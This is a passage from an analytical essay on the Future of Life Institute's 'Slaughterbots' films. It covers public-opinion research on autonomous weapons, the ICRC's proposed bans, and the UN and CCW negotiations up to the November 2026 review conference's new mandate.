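Before either film came out, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. Most opposed them, and Carpenter found that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference. The label did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. If "slaughterbots" works the same way, it helps FLI by getting journalists to write about the subject, as McFarland did. FLI has kept using the word, including in the title of its 2025 video *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*.

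Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran an experiment, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018, which they summarise at Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that they already had science fiction in mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. The order made no significant difference to the sample as a whole, and once again neither did the label. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans.

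Young and Carpenter concluded that public opposition comes from real worries about the weapons rather than from scaremongering. That seems a fair reply to people who blame *The Terminator* for the campaign's support. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a film like FLI's can persuade anyone, because participants watched nothing during it. They answered questions about films they had seen years before, and those films had no treaty to promote. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, chance alone can move the difference between two percentages by around six points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real shift of three or four points. The result for fans is harder still to interpret, because the researchers could randomise the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched.

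The evidence that opinion can move in the other direction is better. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), another researcher's reply to Carpenter, accepts that Americans widely oppose the weapons in principle. But support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more necessary. This is awkward for FLI, since a government that wants such weapons will present them as necessary. The 2021 film does at least address that argument through the promises its officers make.

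*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action, without reducing their trust in politics. So fiction can shift political attitudes, but willingness to justify violence is very different from support for an arms treaty, and FLI would not have wanted that effect.

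All of these experiments measured ordinary people, and the American public already tended to agree with FLI. Because decisions in Geneva required consensus, the film mattered there only if it, or domestic pressure it created, changed the position of the few governments that objected. Interviews and observation suit that question better than surveys. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* used both to study the influence of science fiction on the campaign, but its subjects were leading campaigners, who were already persuaded. There is little evidence about the objecting governments beyond the Russian ambassador's outburst in 2017.

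## The treaty the film asks for, and what states decided from 2021 to 2026

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the 2021 film's "vision for action" follows the policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Both organizations said that states should adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons through a new treaty.

### The ICRC recommendation

The ICRC published its position on 12 May 2021. It recommends that states:

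- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons strike indiscriminately;
- ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons";
- regulate all other autonomous weapons. This could mean restricting them to military objects, limiting how long, where and on what scale they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and making sure that people supervise them and can switch them off in time.

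The recommendation doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so the ban on targeting people would cover a crude machine with a heat sensor as well as a drone with facial recognition. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal under certain conditions, even though tanks have crews.

Campaigners and journalists often shortened the ICRC's three-part advice. In the press release, Javorsky said that "AI must never decide to kill people", which, taken literally, would also rule out the tank hunter. Hambling's Forbes article, which AMU reprints, describes the advice as a ban on weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill people, leaving out both the ban on unpredictable weapons and the regulation of the rest. *Slaughterbots are here*, on FLI's campaign website, lists all three parts, with the ban on human targets first, and adds that the ICRC does not want to prohibit every military use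 of AI.

The missing parts matter in practice. The ban on targeting people would have covered the ten Ukrainian quadcopters, if the account of them is true, but not the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which was looking for propane tanks. The proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have covered that drone, since a gas station is not military by nature and there were civilians around it.

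### Precise weapons and the moral objection

The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A treaty that only repeated this rule might not cover the drones in the 2017 film, which hit exactly the people their senders chose. The ICRC's ban would cover them because it depends on what a weapon targets, however accurate the weapon is.

This also makes the ban hard for armies to accept. It would forbid them to use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers even if the weapon never harmed a civilian. The ICRC's reasons are partly practical, since the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a machine may not recognise them. But its main objection is moral. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objected to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions at all: "That's not something that you can fix with better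 technology." Evidence about accuracy cannot settle a moral disagreement. A government that doesn't share the ICRC's moral view may see good reason to ban unpredictable weapons but much less reason to ban precise ones.

### Whether a ban would stop terrorists and criminals

In a 2017 passage that Mind Matters quotes, Scharre wrote that nothing can keep the technology from terrorists. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* makes a similar argument and uses the 2017 film as evidence. Amazon already sold small quadcopters that could fly preprogrammed routes, and the iPhone X could recognise faces. The article concludes that "the genie is already out of the bottle".

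Tegmark replied partly by pointing to the stigma and controls that have kept biological weapons rare, and to manufacturers vetting their large customers. He also told Hambling that the United States, Britain and China have no interest in weapons of mass destruction "so cheap that all our adversaries can afford them".

The comparison with biological weapons is weaker than it looks. Armies could give up germ weapons fairly easily because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, and it is hard to stigmatise a weapon that armies depend on. Even the ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret programme after it joined.

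Tegmark's argument about the great powers is more persuasive as logic, but their behaviour since 2021 doesn't support it. The United States has opposed a binding treaty throughout. Its government may think the weapons will not spread, or that it would gain more from having them than it would lose when others got them.

The CCW governs weapons in armed conflict, which limits what a CCW protocol could do about the crimes in the 2021 film. Shooting voters at a polling station in peacetime is already murder under national law, whoever or whatever chose the victims, and a protocol would add nothing to that. It would not normally bind a police force that sends drones against protesters either. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) includes this limit in its opening definition, which applies "within the scope of the application of the CCW", though those words were still in square brackets.

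A treaty could therefore affect the crimes in the film only indirectly, by reducing the number of weapons that criminals could buy or steal. A ban on use in war would do little to reduce that number. The Biological Weapons Convention goes further by forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requiring them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" at least covers design.

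### From the Sixth Review Conference to the General Assembly

The expert group ended its December 2021 session without consensus on what to recommend, and the Sixth Review Conference, which met the following week, did not open negotiations. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* singled out the opposition of Russia and the United States, and counted 68 countries that wanted a legal instrument. Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, counted only 30 countries that supported a treaty banning the weapons. The figures probably differ because a government can want binding rules without wanting a ban. Euronews also listed China, Israel and India as strong opponents of a ban, although China had not taken a clear position in the talks that autumn.

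The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Amnesty and other campaigners wanted willing states to leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. States instead took the subject to the UN General Assembly while continuing to talk in Geneva. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions cannot impose a weapons ban.

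In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December and later held informal consultations in New York. Meanwhile, the CCW's members gave the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the group's Dutch chair called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing to the New York consultations. The wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft without agreeing on its purpose.

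FLI published a follow-up video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, on 26 March 2025, according to its page for the video. Viewers are asked in the summary on the campaign website whether their country will support a treaty that prohibits "the most unpredictable and dangerous" weapons and regulates those that people can meaningfully control. The summary does not single out weapons that target people, although a ban on those was the main demand of the 2021 film. The website describes the approach that many states support in similar terms, as a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and rules for the rest. FLI's count of over 100 countries in favour of a binding instrument therefore does not show how many would ban the slaughterbots in its films.

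### The expert group's report of September 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the expert group's work. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number of supporting countries at 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. That is a majority of about 55 percent, but the CCW does not make decisions by vote.

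The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at the end of a session that ran past midnight. It weakened the text to reach that consensus. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to ethics, and it covers only the laws of war, whereas the draft covered international law as a whole. For the film's scenario, the loss of "design and development" is probably the most serious change, because rules on those stages could keep weapons from reaching the black market.

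The objectors also got references to predictability removed instead of arguing over how to define it. When the ICRC published its recommendation five years earlier, Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon" if states took it up.

The surviving text still does more than restate general principles. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the main provisions. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of operation, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. But the text includes neither of the ICRC's two proposed bans. The ICRC told states that both were still open questions for a protocol, and that the text left out the ban on unpredictable weapons despite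 broad support for it.

On 29 October, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The majority slightly overstates support for a binding treaty, because an instrument does not have to be binding. Some governments that voted for the resolution probably resisted a binding protocol less than a month later.

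FLI tried to increase domestic pressure for a treaty. In October it released *Will We Let AI Kill People?*, a free documentary about the talks. It also polled about 2,000 adults in each of Britain, France and Germany. Support for a treaty ranged from 87 percent in Germany to 94 percent in Britain.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one, so they negotiated informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar tactic two years earlier, when Russia held up the annual meeting's rules of procedure to restrict observers.

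The members considered three main proposals. The United States argued for a non-binding text, which states could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. A third proposal gave the negotiators until 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. The figures in the table come from 日本時事新聞.

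| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Majority proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

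*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the majority proposal became the final decision. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigned for a treaty, and describes closed-door meetings, so some of the account is hearsay. The outcome it describes does match press reports.

By Thursday evening, the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets. Somebody had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. Overnight, this changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but carry "the presumption of a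 protocol", and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

At around two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters of a treaty had by then given up any guarantee that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

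Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, as well as Russia, had resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. So none of the three governments whose citizens FLI had polled pushed for a fully binding protocol, despite overwhelming support for a treaty at home. People can tell a pollster that they want a treaty without caring enough to punish their government for ignoring them.

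Even so, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an overwhelming majority at the conference wanted a mandate leading to a binding treaty. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico the states that had pushed hardest gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

### What the new mandate allows

The expert group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will also consider whether the laws need further development, and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group's first session starts on 1 March 2027.

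Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" and blamed the consensus principle. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes him as saying that states had decided "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it negatively, given that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

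Tegmark's word "empty" is slightly too harsh. States kept the verb "elaborate" from December 2021 but changed its object from "possible measures" to "an instrument", after using "elements of an instrument" in 2023. The expert group must also directly address the question of a binding protocol, which its previous mandate avoided. But a state that opposes a protocol can still block the group's recommendation, or block the protocol itself when the states meet in 2028. The mandate also does not require the group to discuss a ban on targeting people, which is what the film demands, so on that point Tegmark's description is close to accurate.

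Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. A separate treaty could include both of the ICRC's bans, because no opponent could veto the text. But it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. Anna Hehir of FLI told NPR after the conference that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty without the main producers would do little at first to limit that supply. It would have to rely on the stigma Tegmark described in 2021 and on manufacturers in member states refusing to sell.
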